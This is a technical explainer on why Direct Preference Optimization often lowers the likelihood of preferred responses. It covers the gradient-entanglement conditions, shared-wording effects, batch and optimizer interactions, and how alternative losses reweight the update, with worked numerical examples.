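# Why DPO lowers the likelihood of preferred responses: gradient explanations, sample similarity and projected-gradient remedies

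## How DPO can succeed while the preferred response becomes less likely

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model. Developers still use DPO; the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage for two models from the Japanese LLM-jp project, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

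During DPO training, the model often becomes less likely to produce the preferred answers while the training loss, the number that training reduces, keeps improving. This happens even when the code is correct, because the loss depends on a difference between two quantities, and that difference can grow while both quantities fall.

### Probabilities, pairs and the reference model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

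$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of a response is often a product of hundreds of numbers below one, which is tiny, so researchers take its natural logarithm. This log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely response. A value of -50 means a probability of roughly 2 in 10²², which is normal for a paragraph of text because the model could write so many others. The discussion below is about changes in log-probability. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

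DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser"). A person or another AI system judged the chosen response to be better. The two responses may come from the model being trained or from an older dataset. The pair records only their ranking, so both might be excellent or both poor.

Before training on the preference pairs, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict good example responses token by token. This raises the log-probability of the examples, which are sometimes the chosen responses from the preference dataset itself. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DPO starts from the same parameters and measures every change against the frozen copy.

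### The loss

Write $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response, and $s_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $s_l^{\text{ref}}$ for those that the reference model gives. For one preference pair the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[(s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}) - (s_l - s_l^{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The first difference, $s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}$, is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began: zero at the start, negative if the response has become less likely. The second is the same quantity for the rejected response. Multiplied by $\beta$, each is what the DPO literature calls an implicit reward, and papers often plot these rewards instead of the raw log-probabilities. A chosen reward below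 zero means that the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model.

The square bracket subtracts the second change from the first. If the "margin" is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the bracket equals the current margin minus the reference model's margin. This difference is scaled by the constant $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Typical values range from about 0.1 to 0.5, the value used for LLM-jp-4. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which in the derivation represents the probability that a judge would pick $y_w$ over $y_l$. Taking the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

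Now take a pair whose log-probabilities start at -50 and -52, and let training move them to -60 and -75. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | -50 | -52 | 2 | 0.693 |
| After training | -60 | -75 | 15 | 0.241 |

The loss has dropped by almost two thirds, even though the chosen response is now 22,000 times less likely. The loss would also be 0.241 if training had moved the two log-probabilities to -40 and -55, or to any other pair with the same gap of 15.

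Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification because a margin-based loss specifies how far apart the two log-probabilities should be but not what either should be. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose together in one of their training runs and fell together in another, and the margin widened in both.

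The absolute level drops out of the loss at an identifiable step in the derivation. Under the RLHF objective, the best possible model $\pi^*$ for a reward function $r$ satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, there to make the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. DPO avoids it by solving the equation for the reward and subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, whereupon $Z(x)$ cancels. This is what makes the method cheap. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that it is also what makes displacement possible, because a dataset with a single pair per prompt then carries too little information to settle how much probability the two responses should hold between them. That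 accounts for the freedom to fall. It does not yet say why training should so often use that freedom in the downward direction.

### The gradient

The direction of movement comes from the gradient. The gradient of a quantity is a list with one entry per parameter, each entry being the rate at which the quantity rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay put. Training takes many small steps against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, that gradient is

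$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\,g_w - g_l\,\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards, $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability (the chosen gradient) and $g_l$ that of the rejected response's (the rejected gradient). Since a training step goes against $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, it adds a multiple of $g_w$ to the parameters and subtracts the same multiple of $g_l$. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use the term "negative gradient" for an explicit downward push of this kind, which plain supervised fine-tuning lacks.

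The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ scales the pair's gradient. It starts at one half and shrinks as the margin widens. In the example above it ends at 0.21, a little under half its original value. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change in likelihoods would have left it at 0.0015. The factor never reaches exactly zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss slightly.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described the first term in the bracket as increasing the likelihood of the preferred response and the second as decreasing the likelihood of the dispreferred one. Each description is correct for a small step along that term alone. But a training step applies both terms at once to the same parameters, and subtracting $g_l$ can lower the preferred response's likelihood more than adding $g_w$ raises it.

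### Likelihood displacement

Reports of the fall accumulated during 2024. In April, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, described it as well observed, crediting Pal and colleagues, and reproduced it on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. After SFT, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both declined as the margin grew. They also argued that users should expect some decline. The same month, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found the fall in a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-chat, on grade-school mathematics problems. Their chosen responses were worked solutions with the right final answer, and their rejected ones had a wrong answer. Under standard DPO, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training, and fell more steeply when the model had first gone through SFT on them.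 Accuracy on test problems still rose from 55.6% to 61.8%.

The name came in October, from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their definition compares a model before training (parameters $\theta_{\text{init}}$) and after it ($\theta_{\text{fin}}$), and supposes that training has in fact reduced the loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower afterwards:

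$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y_w \mid x)$$

They also use the term for a single pair whose chosen response has become less likely. The average can hide such cases, since some chosen responses may become more likely while others become less likely. The definition leaves out the rejected response, but if a pair's DPO loss has improved and its chosen log-probability has fallen, its rejected log-probability must have fallen further.

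Probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose, other responses gain. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. In their simplest experiments, they gave a model a statement, had it answer in one token whether it agreed, and ran DPO on that single prompt. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was benign, because the tokens that gained included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front, which are separate tokens but give the user the same answer. The displacement was catastrophic when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained included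 "Yes".

The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to the damage done. Judging the damage requires looking at which responses became more likely instead. When Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44, far less than in the harmless Llama-3-8B case, yet "yes" and "Yeah" were among the responses that became more likely. The damage can also affect safety. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

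Later work keeps finding the effect. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences and recorded the average log-probabilities along the way:

| | After 1 pass through the data | After 100 passes | After 1000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | -247.2 | -280.5 | -308.3 |
| Rejected | -258.9 | -334.5 | -436.9 |
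| Margin | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

This is the two-line example on a larger scale. The experiment used a small, old model and trained it on the same hundred pairs a thousand times, which no developer would do when training a product. But Im and colleagues (2026) observed displacement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far more typical model, and *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, the chosen reward under DPO rises briefly and then declines steadily.

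Im and colleagues found that the log-probability of most tokens in their DPO-trained model had moved by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the token that fell most in a response had typically fallen by around 10. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, one such drop is enough to make the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of nearly all its other tokens are unchanged.

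### Two families of explanation

Early papers attributed the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to limited model capacity, training on many samples or tokens, or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues found evidence that none of these is necessary, since the likelihood fell even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token responses, including in models that had skipped SFT. Any of these factors might still make the fall worse.

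The remaining explanations fall into two groups. The first concerns sample similarity. The more the chosen response resembles the rejected one, in wording or in the model's internal representation, the more its likelihood tends to drop. The second concerns gradient dynamics, or how an update that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response also changes the likelihood of other responses, including the chosen one. The two groups overlap considerably because similar responses tend to have similar gradients.

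Both rely on a first-order approximation from calculus. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so one can estimate how a small training step changes a log-probability from its gradient alone. The estimate is the inner product of the gradient and the step, which is found by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the change in the corresponding parameter and adding up the results. Suppose a model had only two parameters, the chosen gradient were (3, 1), and a step changed the parameters by (0.01, -0.02). The chosen log-probability would then change by about 0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01.

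The inner product of two gradients is positive when they mostly push parameters in the same direction, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they mostly push in opposite directions. The estimate is good for one small step, but the gradients change over thousands of steps. Sasaki and Sato fix the gradients at their starting values in their theory, and caution that this simplification may fail during the training of large models.

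## How the update for one response moves the other

Yuan and colleagues used the first-order estimate to calculate how a DPO step changes the log-probability of each response in a pair. They called the result gradient entanglement because the change in either response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other.

### One DPO step on one pair

With a learning rate of $\eta$, the small positive number that scales each training step, a DPO step on a single pair changes the parameters by

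$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$$

Every factor in $C$ is positive, so $C$ affects the length of the step but not its direction. The estimated change in the chosen log-probability is the inner product of $g_w$ with this step. Writing $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ for the inner product of the two gradients, and $\|g_w\|^2$ for that of $g_w$ with itself (its squared length), the change is

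$$\Delta s_w \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

The first term is the rise that the chosen response would get if the update only added $g_w$. The second is the side effect of subtracting $g_l$. The same calculation for the rejected response gives

$$\Delta s_l \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

Here the second term is the intended decrease, and the first is the side effect of raising the chosen response's likelihood. A positive inner product reduces both the rise in the chosen response's likelihood and the fall in the rejected response's, while a negative one increases both.

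These two lines give the gradient condition. The update makes the chosen response more likely if the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$ and less likely if it is larger. It makes the rejected response less likely if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$ and more likely if it is larger.

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in the margin:

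$$\Delta(s_w - s_l) \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - 2\langle g_w, g_l\rangle + \|g_l\|^2\right) = C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

Because a squared length cannot be negative, a step on one pair always widens that pair's margin to first order, unless the two gradients are identical, in which case neither log-probability changes. The wider margin lowers the loss whether each log-probability rises or falls.

### Three possible outcomes

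| | Chosen | Rejected | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | rises | falls | inner product below both squared lengths |
| Both fall | falls | falls further | inner product above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ |
| Both rise | rises further | rises | inner product above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ but below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ |

The remaining combination, in which the chosen response becomes less likely and the rejected one more likely, cannot happen. It would require the inner product of the two gradients to exceed both of their squared lengths, but the inner product is at most the product of the lengths, which lies between the two squares.

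A model with two parameters is enough to see the middle row at work. Let the chosen gradient be (1, 0) and the rejected gradient (2, 1). Their inner product is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2, and their squared lengths are 1 and 5. Since 2 is above 1 and below 5, both responses should fall. The DPO step is in the direction (1, 0) - (2, 1) = (-1, -1). Its inner product with the chosen gradient is -1 and with the rejected gradient -3, so the margin grows by 2. (All three figures are in units of $C$; with $C = 0.01$ the chosen log-probability would drop by 0.01.)

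Increasing the first parameter makes both responses more likely, but the rejected response is twice as sensitive to it. Adding the chosen gradient raises this parameter by 1 and subtracting the rejected gradient lowers it by 2, for a net decrease of 1. The chosen response depends only on this parameter, so it becomes less likely.

If the judge had preferred the other response, the gradients would swap roles and the step would be (1, 1). The changes would be +3 for the chosen response and +1 for the rejected one, so the margin would again grow by 2. Reversing the label therefore makes both likelihoods rise instead of fall, even though the model and the two responses are the same.

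The inner product mixes two properties that are worth separating, the angle between the gradients and their lengths. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity $\rho$, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposed. In these terms, the chosen response falls under DPO exactly when

$$\rho\,\|g_l\| > \|g_w\|$$

The rejected gradient must therefore be more than $1/\rho$ times as long as the chosen one for the chosen response's likelihood to fall, so a high cosine alone is not enough. In the example, the cosine is about 0.89 and the rejected gradient is 2.24 times as long, well above the required 1.12. If the two gradients had equal lengths, a small step on the pair alone could not lower the chosen response's likelihood, however closely aligned they were. Yuan and colleagues sometimes summarize their result as synchronized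 movement when the gradients are similar, which leaves out the lengths. One common reason for unequal lengths is unequal word counts. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a longer response will often have a longer gradient.

### Losses with unequal weights

DPO multiplies the two gradients by the same factor. Many later losses do not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, point out that any loss computed from the two log-probabilities produces a step of the form

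$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l)$$

where $d_w$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and $d_l$ the rate at which it rises with the rejected one. The model and the data fix the two directions, so the design of the loss matters only through these two update weights. Repeating the earlier calculation gives the general form, which Yuan and colleagues had also derived:

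$$\Delta s_w \approx \eta\left(d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta s_l \approx \eta\left(d_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

Only the ratio $d_w/d_l$ affects the signs of the two changes. For the example vectors, the chosen response holds steady or rises once the ratio reaches 2, and the rejected response starts to rise past 2.5. With weights of 2.25 and 1, the chosen response gains 0.25 and the rejected one loses 0.5. Chen and colleagues call the range between these two limits the disentanglement band. Reweighting the gradients can therefore keep the chosen response from falling, while projected-gradient methods such as DPO-PG change the direction of the update instead.

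Unequal weights can also make the margin shrink. If the weights in the example are 4 and 1, the chosen response gains 2 but the rejected one gains 3, so the margin shrinks by 1. The loss can still go down, because with unequal weights it no longer depends only on the unweighted margin.

Yuan and colleagues worked out the weights for a range of published alternatives to DPO:

| Loss | Departure from DPO | $d_w/d_l$ |
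|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | adjusts the required margin for length | 1 |
| SimPO, IPO (averaged version) | average each log-probability over the response's tokens | rejected length ÷ chosen length |
| CPO, RRHF, SLiC-HF | add a term that rewards a higher chosen log-probability | above 1 in typical use |
| DPOP | adds a penalty while the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model | above 1 while the penalty applies |
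| SPPO | pulls the two log-probabilities toward separate targets | above 1 |
| KTO | scores the two responses separately | depends on the settings |

In SimPO, if the rejected response has 60 tokens and the chosen one has 40, the ratio of the chosen gradient's weight to the rejected gradient's weight is 1.5, which partly offsets the rejected gradient's larger norm. When the chosen response is longer, the ratio is below 1 and the chosen response has less protection than under DPO, though it may also need less. In SPPO, the chosen weight is a large constant minus the chosen log-probability, and the rejected weight is the same constant plus the rejected log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so the chosen weight is always larger. If the constant is 1000 and both log-probabilities are -130, the ratio is 1130 to 870, or about 1.3.

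### Nine losses on Reddit summaries

To test whether real training follows this pattern, Yuan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with nine of these losses, including DPO but not KTO. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained directly on TL;DR, a dataset of human-ranked pairs of Reddit summaries. Every run had the same learning rate and used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They tracked the average log-probabilities on held-out pairs for several thousand steps.

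DPO and R-DPO, the two losses with a ratio of 1, tended to lower the log-probabilities of both responses, the rejected one more than the chosen one. SPPO raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one. The four losses that explicitly favour a high likelihood for the chosen response (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF) consistently raised its log-probability. SimPO and IPO widened the margin without reliably raising the chosen response's average log-probability per token.

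The result for DPO on Mistral 7B is less clear than the others. When comparing the nine losses, Yuan and colleagues say that DPO lowers both log-probabilities, but they describe their plot for this model as showing an overall rise, especially late in training. An early dip followed by a recovery would fit both descriptions. On Llama 3 8B, both log-probabilities clearly fell.

They also measured the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients during training. It stayed at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for both models and all nine losses, which is high because two unrelated vectors with millions of entries would have a cosine near zero. The cosines were too similar across losses to explain why one loss raised the likelihood of the chosen response and another lowered it. The remaining possible explanations are the weights, as the theory predicts, or the gradient lengths.

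With cosines in this range, the rejected gradient has to be only 11% to 25% longer than the chosen one to violate the condition and make both responses' likelihoods fall under DPO. Yuan and colleagues plotted the cosines but not the lengths, so it is unknown whether it was that much longer. Their measurements show that the two gradients overlap heavily, but not that the condition was violated in the runs where the chosen response's likelihood fell.

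### Other pairs in the batch

Nobody trains on one pair at a time for long. A training step normally averages the gradients of a batch of pairs, 32 in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. For pair $j$ in a batch of $N$, the estimated change in the chosen log-probability becomes

$$\Delta s_w^{(j)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \left\langle g_w^{(j)},\; g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)} \right\rangle$$

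The gradient condition covers only the term in which $i = j$. A batch of 32 has 31 other terms, each measuring how the update for another pair moves this response. Each may be small, but their sum can exceed the pair's own term.

Training on two pairs together can lower the likelihood of a chosen response, even if each pair alone would raise the likelihood of its own. Suppose pair A has gradients (1, 0) for its chosen response and (0, 1) for its rejected one, and pair B has (-1, 1) and (1, 1). Trained alone, A's step is (1, -1), which raises its chosen response by 1 and lowers its rejected one by 1. B's step is (-2, 0), which raises its chosen response by 2 and lowers its rejected one by 2. The sum of the steps is (-1, -1), which lowers both of A's responses by 1 and leaves A's margin unchanged. A batch update is guaranteed to make progress on the total loss, but not on every pair.

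Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran essentially this experiment on a language model. For 64 prompts, they had ChatGPT-4o write a chosen and a rejected response. They added an unrelated response and a copy of the chosen one with light edits, such as swapped synonyms. They first took one gradient step on each pair separately, starting from the same model each time. The chosen response and its edited copy became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the unrelated response's likelihood hardly changed. When they then took one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

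In the single-pair runs, the gradient condition evidently held, and the fall appeared only when the pairs shared a step. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to similarity in meaning between responses, which makes an update aimed at one response move others too. Their theorem about DPO steps assumes that each response's probability can move independently of the rest. Under that assumption, a chosen response that wins every comparison it appears in must become more likely, so the fall must come from the coupling between responses that the theorem leaves out. However, the joint update, as they write it, sums the pairs' gradients without dividing by the number of pairs. The joint step may therefore have been much longer than the single ones, and step length has effects of its own.

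A smaller experiment by Yuan and colleagues raises a similar puzzle. They trained GPT-2, an old and small model, to label the sentiment of short texts, using pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment" and "It has a negative sentiment". The likelihood of the chosen response fell, which they took to agree with the gradient condition because the inner product of the two gradients was positive. But a positive inner product is not enough to cause a fall, and the cosines in these runs were about 0.4 at most. For the condition to explain the fall, the rejected gradient would have to be at least about two and a half times as long as the chosen one, which seems implausible for two sentences that differ by one word.

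Interference between pairs plausibly contributes to the drop in the chosen response's likelihood but cannot fully explain it. The rejected label for a happy text is the chosen label for a sad one, so updates on different pairs can conflict. But the pairs overlapped just as completely when the answers were the single words "positive" and "negative", and in that version the chosen response became more likely.

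### Optimizers and long steps

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative. Chen and colleagues used AdamW, and Kim and colleagues used Adam for their full training runs. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. On the first step, every parameter moves up or down by almost exactly the same amount.

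Rescaling each parameter's update can reverse the outcome for the chosen response. Suppose the chosen gradient is (1, 2) and the rejected gradient is (4, 1). A plain DPO step has direction (-3, 1) and changes the chosen log-probability by -3 + 2 = -1. If both components are rescaled to the same size, the step becomes (-1, 1) and the change is -1 + 2 = +1. The rejected response falls either way. The same three outcomes are still possible, and the margin still grows, but which outcome occurs now depends on inner products that weight each parameter differently, so an ordinary cosine, like those Yuan and colleagues plotted, is only an approximate guide.

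Adam's update also includes momentum from earlier batches. This momentum can raise or lower the likelihood of either response in the current pair, so the guarantee about the margin no longer holds either.

Whether a pair meets the condition also depends on which parameters are trained. With LoRA, the relevant gradients have entries only for the added parameters, so a pair that meets the condition under LoRA might fail it if every parameter were trained.

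The first-order estimate is less accurate for long steps. Log-probabilities are concave in the scores, so they rise less and fall more than the estimate predicts. Suppose a model gives two tokens equal probability, and a step shifts the difference between their scores by 2. The first-order estimate is that one log-probability rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, but the actual changes are a rise of 0.57 and a fall of 1.43. A long enough step can therefore lower the log-probability of a chosen response even when the condition predicts a slight rise.

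Preference training usually takes small steps. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. But forecasting a whole run from the condition would require knowing how the cosine, the two lengths and the weights change during training.

### Does the condition predict the fall?

For one small step on one pair, the gradient condition is true by construction, because it is the first-order change in the chosen response's log-probability, written as two terms. Checking it before the step amounts to computing whether that log-probability will rise or fall. Saying that the chosen response fell because the inner product exceeded $\|g_w\|^2$ therefore only redescribes the fall in terms of gradients. The redescription is still useful because it shifts the question to what makes the inner product large and the rejected gradient long, though it doesn't explain either.

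The condition is more informative when it links different losses. The pattern across the nine losses on TL;DR fits it, but much of that pattern is to be expected anyway, since a loss with an added reward for a likely chosen response ought to make that response more likely. The same set-up allows a sharper test, which Yuan and colleagues do not report. Every run starts from the same model, so on the first batch the gradients of the two log-probabilities are the same under all nine losses, and only their weights differ. A single set of inner products and lengths should then account for the initial direction of both log-probabilities under every loss.

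Chen and colleagues tracked the ratio $d_w/d_l$ while training models from Pythia-410M up to Qwen2.5-7B with several losses. They compared the ratio, and the limits that the gradients set for it at each moment, with the actual paths of the two log-probabilities. CPO had a low cosine, which leaves a wide gap between the limits, but its ratio was often at or above the upper limit, and both responses became more likely. On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO's ratio went outside the limits, and DDRO failed to both lower the likelihood of the rejected response and preserve that of the chosen one. The condition correctly indicated this failure, whereas the form of the loss, which scores the two responses in separate terms, might have suggested that DDRO was safe.

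In DIL-BCE, another loss with separate terms, the weights can change during a run. Here $d_w$ is $\sigma(-(s_w - s_w^{\text{ref}}))$ and $d_l$ is $\sigma(s_l - s_l^{\text{ref}})$. Both are one half at the start, so the first step points the same way as a DPO step and can lower the chosen response just as easily. But once the chosen log-probability has dropped by 1 and the rejected one by 3, the weights are 0.73 and 0.05, and the update consists almost entirely of raising the chosen response. Based on the formula, one would expect the chosen response at worst to fall early in training and then recover. Chen and colleagues found that training could take a while to reach the regime in which the chosen response holds and the rejected one falls, and that DIL-BCE then kept its ratio steadily within the limits.

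The paper uses the equations to work out the direction of change, not to predict exact paths, and notes that the ratio fluctuates between batches and under adaptive optimizers. The condition and the paths also agree partly because both come from the same gradients. Rescaling the two weights while leaving the rest of the loss unchanged gives better evidence, because runs that had been lowering the likelihood of the chosen response then preserved it more often. The balance of the weights is therefore a cause of the fall in real training, with batches and AdamW included, though perhaps not the only one.

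Changing which tokens count can also alter the inner product. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from several points in DPO training and computed the two gradients for the same pairs, once from all the tokens and once without the most frequent ones, such as "the", commas and line breaks. Leaving those tokens out lowered the average cosine between the gradients at every checkpoint. Because the model and the pairs were identical in each comparison, some of the overlap between the gradients must come from common tokens that carry little information about which response is better. They rightly present this as a diagnostic, not a general cure for entanglement, since dropping tokens also changes the lengths of both gradients, and a lower cosine alone does not determine whether the chosen response's likelihood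 falls.

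## How shared wording lowers the preferred response

The earliest explanation for the large inner product and the long rejected gradient was that the paired responses share wording. *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reported that the chosen response's log-probability fell during DPO training on datasets whose paired responses had a small edit distance, meaning that inserting, deleting or substituting a few tokens turns one response into the other. An example is two solutions to the same arithmetic problem that differ in one digit.

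DPO raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, so its effects on the tokens they share cancel out up to the first difference. After that, the same token follows two different contexts, and the model may be more confident of it in one than in the other. Pal and colleagues assumed that the model gives each shared later token at least as much probability after the chosen wording as after the rejected wording, and every other token at most as much. That is plausible for mathematics, where the rest of a correct solution should be easier to predict from a correct step than from a wrong one. The downward push then acts where the model is less certain and the gradient is larger. If the model uses much the same parameters in both contexts, this push outweighs the upward one, and the shared token becomes less likely in both responses.

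According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers tried DPO and four other methods, then chose DPO-Positive, the loss with an added penalty that Pal and colleagues had proposed. They say they chose it because DPO can lower the likelihood of the chosen response, especially when the two responses barely differ.

### A pair that differs in one token

Yuan and colleagues turn the argument into a token-by-token calculation. They compare two responses of equal length that differ in one token somewhere in the middle. They use a simplified model whose trainable parameters are the scores it gives to each token in the vocabulary at each position. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

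In the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to these scores, the token's own entry is 1 minus its probability, and every other token's entry is the negative of that token's probability. With a vocabulary of three tokens and probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the gradient for the first token is (0.2, -0.1, -0.1). The gradient shrinks toward zero as the token's probability approaches 1.

At each position before the two responses differ, both have the same token in the same context. Their gradients are identical and cancel when subtracted, so the log-probabilities there do not change.

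At the differing position the context is still the same, but the tokens are not. Write $s[w]$ for the probability of the chosen response's token there and $s[l]$ for that of the rejected response's token. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves +1 for the chosen token's score, -1 for the rejected token's and 0 for the rest, which gives

$$\Delta \log s[w] \approx 1 - s[w] + s[l]$$

in units of the step's constant $C$. This is never negative. (The main text of the paper prints the two probabilities with their signs reversed; the derivation in its appendix has them right.) If the two tokens are equally likely, the rise is exactly 1. If the model already gives the chosen token 0.9 and the rejected one 0.05, the rise is only 0.15.

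For a shared token $t$ after the difference, let $p$ be the model's next-token distribution following the chosen wording and $q$ the one following the rejected wording. The subtraction leaves $q - p$, so the change for the chosen response is

$$\Delta \log p[t] \approx (1 - p[t])(q[t] - p[t]) - \sum_{v \neq t} p[v]\,(q[v] - p[v])$$

Under Pal and colleagues' assumption, $q[t]$ is at most $p[t]$ and every other $q[v]$ is at least $p[v]$. Neither part of the formula can then be positive, so the token's likelihood falls or, at best, stays the same.

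Suppose $p$ is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), $q$ is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the shared token is the first of the three words. The chosen gradient is (0.2, -0.1, -0.1), the rejected gradient is (0.4, -0.2, -0.2), and the step is their difference, (-0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The token's log-probability falls by 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 in the chosen response and by 0.12 in the rejected one, so the margin still grows. Seventeen such tokens lower the chosen response's log-probability by 1.02, more than a rise of 1 at the differing position can offset.

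The example also shows one way the gradient condition can fail. Both responses contain the same word, so their gradients point in exactly the same direction. The rejected response's gradient is twice as large because the model assigns that word a lower probability after the rejected wording.

How much the chosen response loses depends heavily on how confidently the model predicts the shared tokens. If it gives a shared token a probability of 0.99 after the chosen wording and 0.98 after the rejected one, with the remainder split evenly, the chosen response loses only 0.00015 per token, and it would take more than 6,000 such tokens to cancel a rise of 1. A long shared ending therefore does little harm if the model can predict nearly all of it, since the harm comes from the shared tokens it predicts with less confidence.

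### What the calculation takes for granted

The sign depends on an assumption that preference labels don't guarantee. A judge might prefer a fresh phrase to a cliché, even though the words after a cliché are often easier to predict. Swapping the two distributions in the example reverses the result, and the shared token then gains 0.12 in the chosen response and 0.06 in the rejected one.

Once the two responses diverge, their contexts differ, so the network computes the scores for each separately. When Yuan and colleagues subtract the gradients, they make a less visible assumption that one set of scores serves both. If the two sets were fully independent, the rejected response could not affect the chosen one, and each shared token in the example would gain 0.06 instead of losing it.

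A real network lies between these extremes. In a model where only the last layer trains, that layer computes the scores from a hidden state, the vector of numbers with which the network represents the text so far. If the two hidden states have length 1 and cosine $\kappa$, and one ignores effects between positions, the change per shared token is $0.06 - 0.12\kappa$, which is negative only when $\kappa$ is above 0.5. The cosine is probably well above 0.5 when two long passages differ in one unimportant word, but it may not be when they diverge on an important one.

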